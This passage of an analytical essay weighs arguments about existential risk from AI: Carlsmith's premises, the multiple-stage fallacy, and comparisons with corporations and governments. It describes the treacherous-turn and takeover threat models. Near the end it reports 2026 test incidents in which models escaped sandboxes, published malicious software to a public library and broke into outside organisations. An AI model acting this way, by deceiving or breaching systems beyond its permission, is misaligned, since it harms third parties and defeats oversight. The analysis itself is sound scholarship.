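But the conclusion that Häggström saves is weak. He defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, and he reasons that the probability can't be zero because the Tall Order might be false. The probability is also nonzero in the safe world described above, where it is one in a thousand. He stresses that he doesn't mean a tiny number and puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%, but he bases that figure on the many other considerations in a book he had written about AI. An argument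 can use "intelligence" in a single sense throughout and still depend mostly on considerations like those to establish how likely the danger is.

### How the arguments shifted

Garfinkel's main criticism, which doesn't depend on any ambiguity, is that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are far from sufficient to establish a high level of risk. In an online discussion after the interview, he wrote that the theses are not incorrect as traditionally stated, but that many earlier presentations had treated them as almost sufficient. The person he was answering agreed that more assumptions were needed, but saw the theses as an essential first sketch that later writers had filled in, as often happens in a young science.

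Garfinkel was less willing to grant the premise about rapid capability gain. Even Hanson expected fast progress, but the early arguments also required it to be sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place. Garfinkel thought this might be false.

In the interview, Garfinkel also gives a counterexample to counting arguments. If an aeroplane has ten windows, there are 1,024 ways to leave them open or closed, and at least one window is open in 1,023 of those. Yet nobody concludes that the next plane they board will have an open window. Garfinkel didn't think such criticisms made AI safety a waste of time, and he supported the field's growth. But he complained that a lot of money and many careers had come to depend on arguments that few people had examined closely.

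Tom Adamczewski, who worked at the same institute, writes in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined a focus on alignment with the assumption that AI's abilities would jump suddenly. The assumption supported three of Bostrom's claims: a jump could put one AI far ahead of every rival, it would leave people no chance to solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and it would make a "treacherous turn" likely. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. If abilities grew slowly, people would probably see weaker AIs try to deceive them and fail.

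Later writers dropped parts of this case. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump, arguing that if developers fail to solve the alignment problem before AIs spread through the economy, human values will gradually stop determining what happens. Adamczewski couldn't tell whether they thought this would be an existential catastrophe. Others left out the alignment problem and warned that AI could help criminals or dictators, make war between great powers more likely, or produce competition so fierce that it wears away much of what people value. Adamczewski found these newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's and thought the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

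Anyone who changes their mind about one premise has to reconsider the conclusion. Someone who thought catastrophe was likely because of *Superintelligence*, but who no longer expects a sudden jump, needs one of the newer arguments to keep that belief and has to judge how strong it is. For example, they need to explain why people wouldn't fix misaligned AIs early on if those AIs spread slowly. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* reasonably suggested that people might notice a fault long before they knew how to fix it, and might keep using the system because it was aligned enough to be useful. The same commenter still expected people to cope, mostly out of a general faith in humanity.

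### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the best-known attempt to state the argument in terms of probabilities. He first released it in 2021 while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He doubts that the arguments have changed as much as Adamczewski suggests, and thinks the basic worry never required a sudden jump. He also doesn't use orthogonality as a premise, and notes that it covers only what is possible in principle.

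Carlsmith's argument is about AIs with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

Carlsmith gives six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction. Carlsmith (2023) compares their median answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

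| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
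| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith makes the kind of forecast Caplan had asked for. Each of his estimates assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them. The product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four, 5.4% after five, and 5.1% after six.

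The premises also cover what was missing from Yudkowsky's. Premise 2 deals with whether people will build agents, premise 3 with whether good goals are hard to instil, premises 4 and 5 with whether people stop the failures, and premise 6 with how bad the result would be. Premise 3 is worded as a comparison because developers don't set out to build dangerous machines, but somebody might settle for a machine that only looks safe if it is much easier to build than a safe one.

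Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt the premises. Premise 2 could fail if collections of specialised systems can do most jobs without long-term planning. He gives premise 3 only a 40% probability, partly because training might remove most of the tendency to seek power if developers select strongly against it. He would expect a good number of warnings before anything did a trillion dollars of damage. That is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and it would still be far short of everyone on Earth being permanently disempowered.

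In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, without breaking the new figure down by premise. His original central estimate had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Some of the 2021 figures now look out of date. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, makes 65% by 2070 seem low for premise 1. But if premises 1 and 2 were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would still be only about 10%. For a catastrophe to be likely, the figures for premises 3, 4 and 5 would have to be much higher.

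### The dispute over multiplying steps

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version of his argument: people can build APS systems, safe ones are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe, and the unsafe ones go on to disempower humanity. He gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Soares suspected that even 77% was too low because he had reached it by multiplying the three probabilities.

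Yudkowsky calls the mistake that worried Soares the "multiple-stage fallacy". Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes its three parts in a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. First, people don't adjust their estimates enough when they assume the earlier steps have happened. Second, they forget that there may be other routes to the same result. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. For example, ten steps at 80% each have a combined probability of about 11%.

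An estimate of the chance of disaster can be far too low if it doesn't adjust enough for earlier failures. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, with even odds, and a disaster requires three separate safeguards to fail. If alignment is hard, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The first safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82%, and if that fails too, the third has an 89% chance of failing. Multiplying these gives about a 36% chance of disaster, whereas someone who considered each safeguard on its own would use 50% for all three and get 12.5%.

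In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. But a candidate who had survived the first three stages would have been very strong, with much better than even odds at the fourth.

Carlsmith knew about these problems. He wrote the three-premise version partly to check whether the number of steps was distorting his answer, though he admitted he had grown used to thinking in six premises. He also accepted that an AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, for example if somebody released a dangerous system by accident or built one out of curiosity. He therefore treated the product as a lower bound and thought he would add a percentage point or two.

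It is just as easy to overestimate the probability of a detailed story, because each part can seem likely even though all of them have to be true. Six steps at 90% each seem close to certain, but the chance of all six is 53%. Carlsmith points out that forecasting the conclusion directly doesn't avoid this problem, because the conclusion still depends on every step, even if the forecaster doesn't consider them separately.

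Multiplying probabilities can also make disaster look more likely. Harms imagines someone who divides humanity's survival into a hundred separate years and gives each year a 99% chance of going well. Multiplying these gives a 63% chance of disaster, based only on a vague feeling that 99% is a sensible number for a year like 2093.

Bentham's Bulldog estimated the danger in five stages in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the machines down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that each estimate assumed the earlier events had happened.

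Bentham's Bulldog defended his doubts partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning that he relied on general uncertainty rather than the details of the case. Harms replied that this makes no sense for the later steps, which assume that ordinary training and every better method have already failed. In that world, we would know a lot about how hard the problem is and how badly people have handled it, and the later estimates should reflect that. Harms also listed other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient AI to make a biological weapon. That objection has less force because Bentham's Bulldog counted misuse separately and gave it 8%.

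One way to check for the fallacy is to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly and compare it with the product of the premises' probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo did something like this when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. His figures for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall chance at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%.

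A gap like the superforecasters' can arise even if everyone reasoned well, because multiplying a group's median estimates can give a different result from taking the median of each person's own product. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those is 18%.

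Even a fivefold gap is small compared with the disagreement about the premises themselves. Thorstad also reviewed Carlsmith's report, and his figures come to about 0.00002%. Carlsmith and Soares used the same three premises, so the number of steps can't explain why Carlsmith got 5% and Soares 77%. Soares's figure was about 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first premise, 2.7 times for the second, and almost five times for the third. They disagreed most about the third, which concerns whether people could still stop misaligned AIs that were already in use.

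## The objection that the premises prove too much

People already live alongside other people, companies and governments that don't share their goals and usually want more power, and have mostly kept these agents in check. If Yudkowsky's premises are also true of them, and are enough to make AI a critical problem, they should make a supermarket chain a critical problem too.

This is a proves-too-much objection, which applies an argument's reasoning to another case where the conclusion is known to be false. If the reasoning still leads to that conclusion, something in it must be wrong, even if you can't tell which step. In the eleventh century, St Anselm argued that the greatest being anyone can conceive of must exist, because it would be less great if it didn't. A monk called Gaunilo replied that, by the same reasoning, the greatest conceivable island must exist too. Someone who faces such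 an objection can point to a relevant difference between the cases, as Anselm did when he answered that his reasoning didn't apply to islands, or they can accept the surprising conclusion.

A single counterexample does less damage to an argument about probabilities. If an argument implies that every large company has a 1% chance of destroying humanity, one harmless company is very little evidence against it. But if there have been a thousand such companies, and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them would be harmless is about one in 23,000.

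### Caplan's question about people

Caplan asked Yudkowsky what creature, group or species is "automatically nice". This question defeats any argument that relies on the first premise alone, because babies, cats and next-door neighbours aren't automatically nice either, and nobody treats them as critical problems for the world.

Yudkowsky's argument also relies on the premise about capability, which isn't true of people relative to one another. Thomas Hobbes observed in the seventeenth century that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining forces with others. Even the cleverest person has to sleep, and is outnumbered by more than eight billion to one. Where one group of people has been far more capable than another, the weaker group has often suffered terribly. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, though he owed much of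 his success to smallpox and local allies.

Caplan's question is harder to answer if we imagine one person with overwhelming power. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are "fragile", so a future controlled by something with slightly different values could be almost worthless. A machine that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. The idea is that two sets of values can lead to the same choices in everyday life but completely different ones when somebody pursues them to the limit.

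Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that this reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want to maximise the balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They would agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian might empty it of life. By this standard, most people are paperclip maximizers from each other's point of view. Even reading a book that slightly changed your mind might make you one from the point of view of your present self.

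Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he expects a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer. He suggests that much of the imagined danger comes from giving any agent unchecked power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and armies limit what each can do. Caplan is right that people aren't automatically nice, which is one reason constitutions limit the power of presidents. The comparison with people stops being reassuring if AI upsets the balance of power.

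A commenter under Carlsmith's essay thought that similar reasoning would make population growth a threat, because every birth adds somebody with different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the commenter doubted that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. Adding tens of billions of AIs with roughly human abilities might be fine too, unless they were warlike or united against people. This is a good objection to the claim that agents with different values are dangerous in themselves, but it is less reassuring about agents so capable that they would gain nothing by trading with people.

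### Grace's corporations

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a stronger comparison, between AIs and corporations, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace first sets out what she takes to be the usual case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, which is that superhuman AIs will probably pursue goals, that achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that the AIs will be able to take control of the future. She then makes the same argument about corporations.

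Most of the argument for AI risk also applies to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals society wants, and a company that aims only to maximise revenue may be useful for years before it has enough influence to do blatant harm. A large corporation can also do things that no individual could, such as build an airliner. Corporations do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end human life.

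Grace expects defenders of the argument to answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She replies that the argument should then include these differences. That is reasonable, because we can then ask whether AI really differs from corporations in these ways. If corporations are safe because they are incoherent, for example, the argument needs a premise that AIs will be coherent. Grace isn't sure they will be. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed reactions, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to do it or trying to become more single-minded.

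Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each employs only a small fraction of the world's people, and those people want different things, which makes them hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI to have no such limit, because people will keep wanting it to do harder things. If one political party uses AI to place its advertisements, the other party needs an AI that can beat it. They think some of the tasks people set will eventually be harder than taking power from humanity.

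Their answer meets Grace's demand by including the difference in the premise about capability. Grace had defined superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large corporation arguably meets that standard already, but no corporation is more capable than everyone else combined. Her objection therefore works against the claim that an AI would be unstoppable as soon as it could outperform the best individual. It doesn't refute an argument about AIs that become more capable than all of human society, but anyone who makes that argument has to show that AIs will become that capable.

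Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could surpass people: by thinking much faster, by thinking much better, or by combining a large number of minds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations come closest to combining minds, but that Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical groups far more powerful than any that exist today. A company can put ten thousand engineers on a problem, but that doesn't make any of them think faster.

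Grace also doubts that intelligence alone would take an AI very far. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, whereas Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because his society has accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann, working alone, would likewise struggle to outdo a society.

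This is a strong argument against the idea that one fairly clever machine could take over the world in a week. It is weaker against millions of copies working together, because they could amount to a society themselves. Grace guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, though they might have no money or legal rights, and many people might distrust them.

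### Whether powerful agents keep each other in check

*Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), a review of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, used China as an example of an agent much larger than a corporation. Aschenbrenner described China as having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the second-largest military in the world and, in his opinion, very bad goals. He was worried about China but thought that competition generally does a good job of restraining such agents, just as laws and rivals restrain Amazon. He expected competition to restrain AIs too, since people would have plenty of other AIs to defend them. He added that if an AI did start causing havoc, the US Navy could intercept shipments of the chips it needed.

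In notes on the review, Carlsmith answered that no single human being has taken over the world, and human institutions constantly hold each other in check, but chimpanzees still have almost no say in what happens to them. He imagined a world of very powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be too evenly matched for any of them to defeat the others, and people would still lose control. Competition protects people only if they, or AIs they can rely on, are among the serious competitors.

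Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another. Carlsmith wasn't convinced, because a misaligned AI would be an unreliable guard, and helping it win would mean giving it more resources and freedom. But Carlsmith's worry applies only if people can't build aligned AIs that can compete with the misaligned ones. Aschenbrenner accepted that humanity would be doomed if somebody suddenly built a very advanced system in a world like today's. So they disagreed mostly about how capable the safe AIs would be compared with the dangerous ones, and the example of China can't settle that.

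Grace points out that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats and don't rule over them. But gnats need very little that elephants want, while the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's example live in forests that people cut down for timber and farmland. People would be in the gnats' position only if AIs had little use for the land, energy and materials that people depend on.

### Governments as the better comparison

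Governments are the most powerful human organisations, partly because they don't let companies keep nuclear weapons. To learn what happens when agents with imperfect goals become very powerful, we should look at governments before corporations. In the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens and came close to nuclear war several times. Someone who applied Yudkowsky's first two premises to governments in 1900 and concluded that governments were very dangerous would have been right. A defender of the argument can therefore accept its surprising conclusion about governments.

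Caplan accepts part of it. In a book chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also thought exaggerated fears of other disasters might help bring one about, so precaution faces a similar objection. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that any long-lasting totalitarian regime would be worth substantial effort to avoid. Caplan doubted that dangerous AI deserves more attention than dangerous governments, but that is a separate question about priorities.

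But accepting that governments are dangerous does little to help the defender's argument. Spread evenly, Caplan's 5% is a chance of about one in 20,000 each year, and he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. No government has ruled the whole world, and even the worst ones have needed most of their people alive. Around a fifth of Cambodia's population died under the Khmer Rouge in less than four years, but the regime relied on the survivors to grow its rice. The history of governments gives much more support to the claim that powerful agents can do enormous harm than to the claim that they will probably cause human extinction.

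The table applies the premises to all four cases. Its last row adds a condition that Yudkowsky's premises don't mention.

| | One person | Corporation | Government | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its goals need not be good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power would help it achieve its goals | Usually | Usually | Usually | For many goals |
| It can gain capability very fast | No | Sometimes, within limits | Rarely | Disputed |
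| It can become more capable than everyone who might stop it | No | No | At home, sometimes; worldwide, never so far | Disputed |
| It needs people's cooperation to do great harm | Usually | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Governments come closest to satisfying the capability premise inside their own borders, where a ruler may control the army, the police and the newspapers. They have done some of their worst harm there. But many governments that could crush all domestic opposition have never committed mass murder, so disaster isn't the usual result even under these conditions.

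### Differences that matter

Some differences between AIs and corporations are irrelevant, such as the fact that corporations pay tax. We can test whether a difference matters by imagining a corporation without it. Suppose a company could copy its best employee a million times overnight, its staff never resigned or spoke to journalists, and it no longer needed customers. Most people would find that company much more frightening than Amazon, so these differences matter.

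People can also investigate these differences without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. Developers can already copy a model as many times as they have chips to run it, while a company takes years to recruit and train a large workforce. Researchers can test whether copies of a model cooperate with each other against instructions. It is harder to judge whether AI could manage without people, since it still depends on them for chips, electricity and repairs. Corporations need people too, but they would need fewer as they replaced employees with AI, and they would then be a less reassuring comparison.

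Other supposed differences assume what the argument is meant to prove. Saying that AI is different because a misaligned AI would kill everyone only repeats the conclusion. Defining "superintelligence" as the ability to defeat any opposition does the same thing less obviously. A corporation isn't superintelligent by that definition, but nobody has yet shown that an AI would be. People who say that AI will stay under control because it is only a tool also assume their conclusion.

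The claim that an AI's goals would be more alien than a company's is harder to classify. Corporations consist of people, who usually care about their families and do not want to help end the world. AIs did not evolve as people did, but they learn from human writing, and developers select them for being useful. If someone could show that AIs' goals still end up much further from human goals than the pursuit of profit is, that would be a relevant difference. But taking this for granted would assume much of what the argument needs to establish.

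### Disasters that people expected

Caplan's original post on Econlib set the fear of AI beside fears about industrialisation, population growth, nuclear physics and immigration. To estimate the chance that such a fear will come true, he recommended three steps:

1. Start from the base rate, meaning how often disasters of this kind happen. Caplan thinks they must be extremely rare, because otherwise people would be extinct or back in the Stone Age, and nobody gets lucky "a million times in a row".
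2. Consider how long things have gone well. Centuries of success should count for a lot.
3. Find out how long people have been predicting doom from this source. If they have been doing so since 1750, they are probably prone to paranoia about it, whereas a fear that appeared only ten years ago deserves more attention.

The second step offers less reassurance about AI than about industrialisation, which has about 250 years of success behind it. Electronic computers have existed for only about eighty years, and machines far more capable than people have no record at all. The third step is more favourable to Caplan, since robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which dates from 1920, before there were any electronic computers. One of Caplan's readers gave a good example of how such fears persist. Adam Smith noted in the eighteenth century that five years seldom passed without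 some book or pamphlet claiming to show that England was in decline, although the country had been growing richer for over a century. But a fear can also persist because the danger remains. People have worried about nuclear war since 1945, and countries still have nuclear missiles.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much a record without disasters can tell us. If something hasn't happened in n years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). After 2,000 years without a disaster, the chance of one in the next century is about 5%. After 250 years it is 28%, and after 80 years it is 55%. These figures aren't forecasts, because the rule starts by assuming that a very high yearly risk is as likely as a very low one, but they show how much the estimate depends on when we start counting.

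The commenter Koenfucius thought that Caplan had started counting humanity's survivals much too early. Until perhaps ten generations ago, people had no technology that could have destroyed civilisation, so if humanity has survived a million times, the first 999,995 involved no luck. Other readers pointed out that the record looks worse over different periods. Asteroid strikes and huge volcanic eruptions are rare in written history but fairly common over geological time. Prosperous Europeans who feared upheaval in 1914 were largely right, since wars and revolutions soon destroyed the way of life many of them had known.

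Caplan's own favourite policy, open borders, faces a similar difficulty. A reader objected that we can learn little from past immigration about a policy that no modern country has tried. Caplan had praised immigration and computers for working wonders "within the observed range", but open borders and superhuman AI both lie outside that range.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Koenfucius also argued that survivors always see a good record. Millions of other planets might have destroyed themselves, and no one there would have survived to argue from base rates. Koenfucius compared Caplan to a trader who has beaten the market for 20 quarters in a row and credits skill. About one in a million traders guessing at random would do equally well.

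Suppose that the risk of extinction is either 1% or 50% a century, and that humanity has just survived three dangerous centuries. The chance of surviving them was 97% if the risk was low and 12.5% if it was high, so survival seems to favour the low risk by nearly eight to one. But everyone who looks back over those centuries will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about the risk. Others think it is, because people are more likely to be around to ask the question if the risk is low.

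Even if we can learn nothing from our survival, the reply applies only to disasters that would leave no survivors. A worldwide famine in the 1970s would have left many, so the fact that it didn't happen is evidence against the people who predicted it. Survivors can also learn from near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo, and Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if he had had a hotter temper. Yudkowsky puts little weight on this, though, and grants that technology has been good for people for a long time. Survivorship bias makes a good record less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

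### The asteroid

Yudkowsky's main reply is that a good record is no reason to dismiss a known cause of disaster. If telescopes showed a giant asteroid on course to hit Earth, it would still follow the law of gravity, however long living standards had been rising. He calls the trend in living standards a "surface" generalisation and the law of gravity a "deep" one, and thinks we should trust the deep one when they conflict. Every year before 2017 had a lower number, but in 2016 nobody doubted that 2017 was next. Scientists likewise expect carbon dioxide to raise temperatures to levels that local thermometers have never recorded, because they understand how the gas traps heat.

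This also answers Caplan's question about why someone would fear AI and not immigration. Yudkowsky has a causal model in which AI leads to disaster unless something changes, and he has no such model for immigration. He adds that human brains produced all the progress so far, so past progress gives little reason to expect AI to turn out well, just as drawing only white billiard balls from one barrel gives little reason to expect white ones from another.

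The reply is correct but incomplete. Caplan could accept it, since forecasters who start from a base rate are supposed to adjust it when they learn more. How far they should adjust it depends on how reliable the model is. Suppose the base rate of disaster is 1 in 1,000, and astronomers always notice when a collision is coming but raise a false alarm in 1 in 10,000 other cases. After a warning from them, the probability of disaster would be about 91%. Now suppose clever people always produce a convincing argument for disaster when one is coming, but also do so in 1 in 10 cases when it isn't. After hearing their argument, the probability would be only about 1%.

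Astronomers have tested their model of gravity against many observations, and nobody has tested Yudkowsky's model of superhuman AI in that way. He concedes that to many people the laws governing AI won't feel as clear as the law of gravity, and shouldn't. His model also predicts disaster only with further assumptions about what developers will build and how people will respond when something goes wrong. It gives a reason to depart from the base rate, but a much weaker one than the astronomers' model gives in the case of an asteroid.

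### How often such arguments have been wrong

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) offers some evidence about false alarms. He thinks the public first began to expect after the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor notes is roughly the share killed in the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials and nuclear winter. He finds that people usually expect each catastrophe for twenty or thirty years and then lose interest.

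In his account, most of the predictions began with a sound argument that some extreme event would destroy civilisation. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. People then went wrong by treating an event that was possible in principle as one that would happen soon, without showing that anything so extreme was likely. Critics have found the same gap in the argument about AI.

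We can't determine from Landau-Taylor's history exactly how often such arguments fail, because some of the predicted harms may not have arrived because people acted on the warnings. He credits new laws and technology with cleaning up smog and acid rain, and with replacing the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those warnings described what would happen by default, and people then made a special effort to prevent it, so counting them as false alarms underestimates how often such warnings are justified. The list also leaves out harms that people were too slow to worry about, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

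Both sides use global warming as an example. Landau-Taylor includes it among the apocalypses that didn't arrive, while Yudkowsky uses it to show why people should trust a good causal model. These views are compatible. Carbon dioxide has warmed the planet as physicists predicted, but the physics never implied that the world would soon be uninhabitable. Similarly, someone could accept a model of how AI might cause harm and still ask whether it supports a prediction of extinction.

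In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor concedes that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, apart from the general pattern. He then remarks that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation, but he doesn't provide the technical assessment of what AI can do that readers would need by his own standard.

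## The premise that AI has a non-trivial chance of being dangerous

After rejecting Yudkowsky's argument, Caplan suggested repairing it by replacing the first premise, orthogonality, with one he labelled 1′: "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice." He found this premise plausible and thought Yudkowsky's conclusion needed something like it.

Premise 1′ is stronger than orthogonality and weaker than the claim that AI will probably be hostile. Orthogonality is true as long as a dangerous mind could exist, even if no one is likely to build one. Premise 1′ requires the probability of dangerous AI to be large enough to matter in ordinary decisions, such as 1% or 10%. Someone who puts that probability at 5% can accept the premise and still expect AI to turn out well.

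The repair makes the conclusion easier to reach by using a premise that is harder to establish. In Yudkowsky's version, instrumental convergence is a separate step from an AI's goals to dangerous behaviour. Anyone who starts from 1′ has already assumed a real chance of danger, so instrumental convergence becomes part of the evidence for the premise, along with whatever people have learned from observing AI systems.

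Caplan's wording is also vague. He had complained that Yudkowsky gave no unconditional probability with a time frame, but 1′ has neither a time frame nor a numerical probability. The premise could be about each AI or about all of them together. If each of 100 AIs has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63%. "Dangerously un-nice" could also describe either an AI that breaks into a company's computers or one that kills everybody.

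### On purpose or by accident

Caplan accepted premise 1′ "only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". He didn't find this any scarier than the nasty governments that already exist. He was even a little less worried about nuclear war with AI playing a greater role, because human error and passion have mattered so much in nuclear politics.

A dictator's AI that hunts down dissidents is harmful, but it isn't misaligned, because it does what its makers intend. Research on making AI follow its makers' intentions might therefore prevent an accidental paperclip maximizer, but it would do nothing to stop the dictator and might give him a more reliable tool.

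In a comment under Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky asked which of three reasons Caplan had for not worrying about 1′:

- A paperclip maximizer wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than people.
- A paperclip maximizer of around human intelligence wouldn't be dangerous, and none will become much smarter than that.
- AIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximizer are improbable unless governments create them on purpose.

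Caplan didn't answer there. His remark about governments suggests he thought accidental paperclip maximizers were improbable, and his doubts about rapid capability gain suggest he didn't expect one to become much smarter than people anyway.

A reader named John noticed that Caplan had quickly agreed with instrumental convergence, which seems to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident, without a malevolent government. This follows only if developers can easily produce an AI with an open-ended goal and no other concerns to restrain it. But Caplan had accepted Yudkowsky's whole description of a scheming paperclip maximizer without reservation, so he should have explained why only malice would produce one.

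Another reader, roystgnr, thought Caplan had forgotten about bugs, which every large computer program contains. This reader had repaired bugs that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware, and had always begun by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, but the world has no backup to restore. The comparison is only partly apt, because most bugs make a program fail at its task, while people fear an AI that competently does the wrong thing. There were few real examples of that in 2016.

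### Models that attacked real systems

How much 1′ supports depends on the difference between the chance that an AI behaves harmfully and the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some AI will do serious harm that nobody intended, and a 1% chance that such harm grows into a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then 0.9%. People can study how often AI systems behave harmfully by observing them, but nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by AI, so estimates of that chance are forecasts.

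In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had misbehaved during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's July 21 announcement that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's own models broke into three outside organisations. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised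 actions.

Anthropic published a much more detailed assessment in September, by which time it had found a fourth incident. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, which is normal for such tests.

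Anthropic considers the incident with Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that check new software. The model then used what it learned from one of these systems to enter a firm's database.

Along the way, Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since the model sought resources only to finish an exercise. But it did not do everything on Yudkowsky's list. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had hidden its actions, tried to evade oversight or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

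### What the model believed

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September after a series of experiments.

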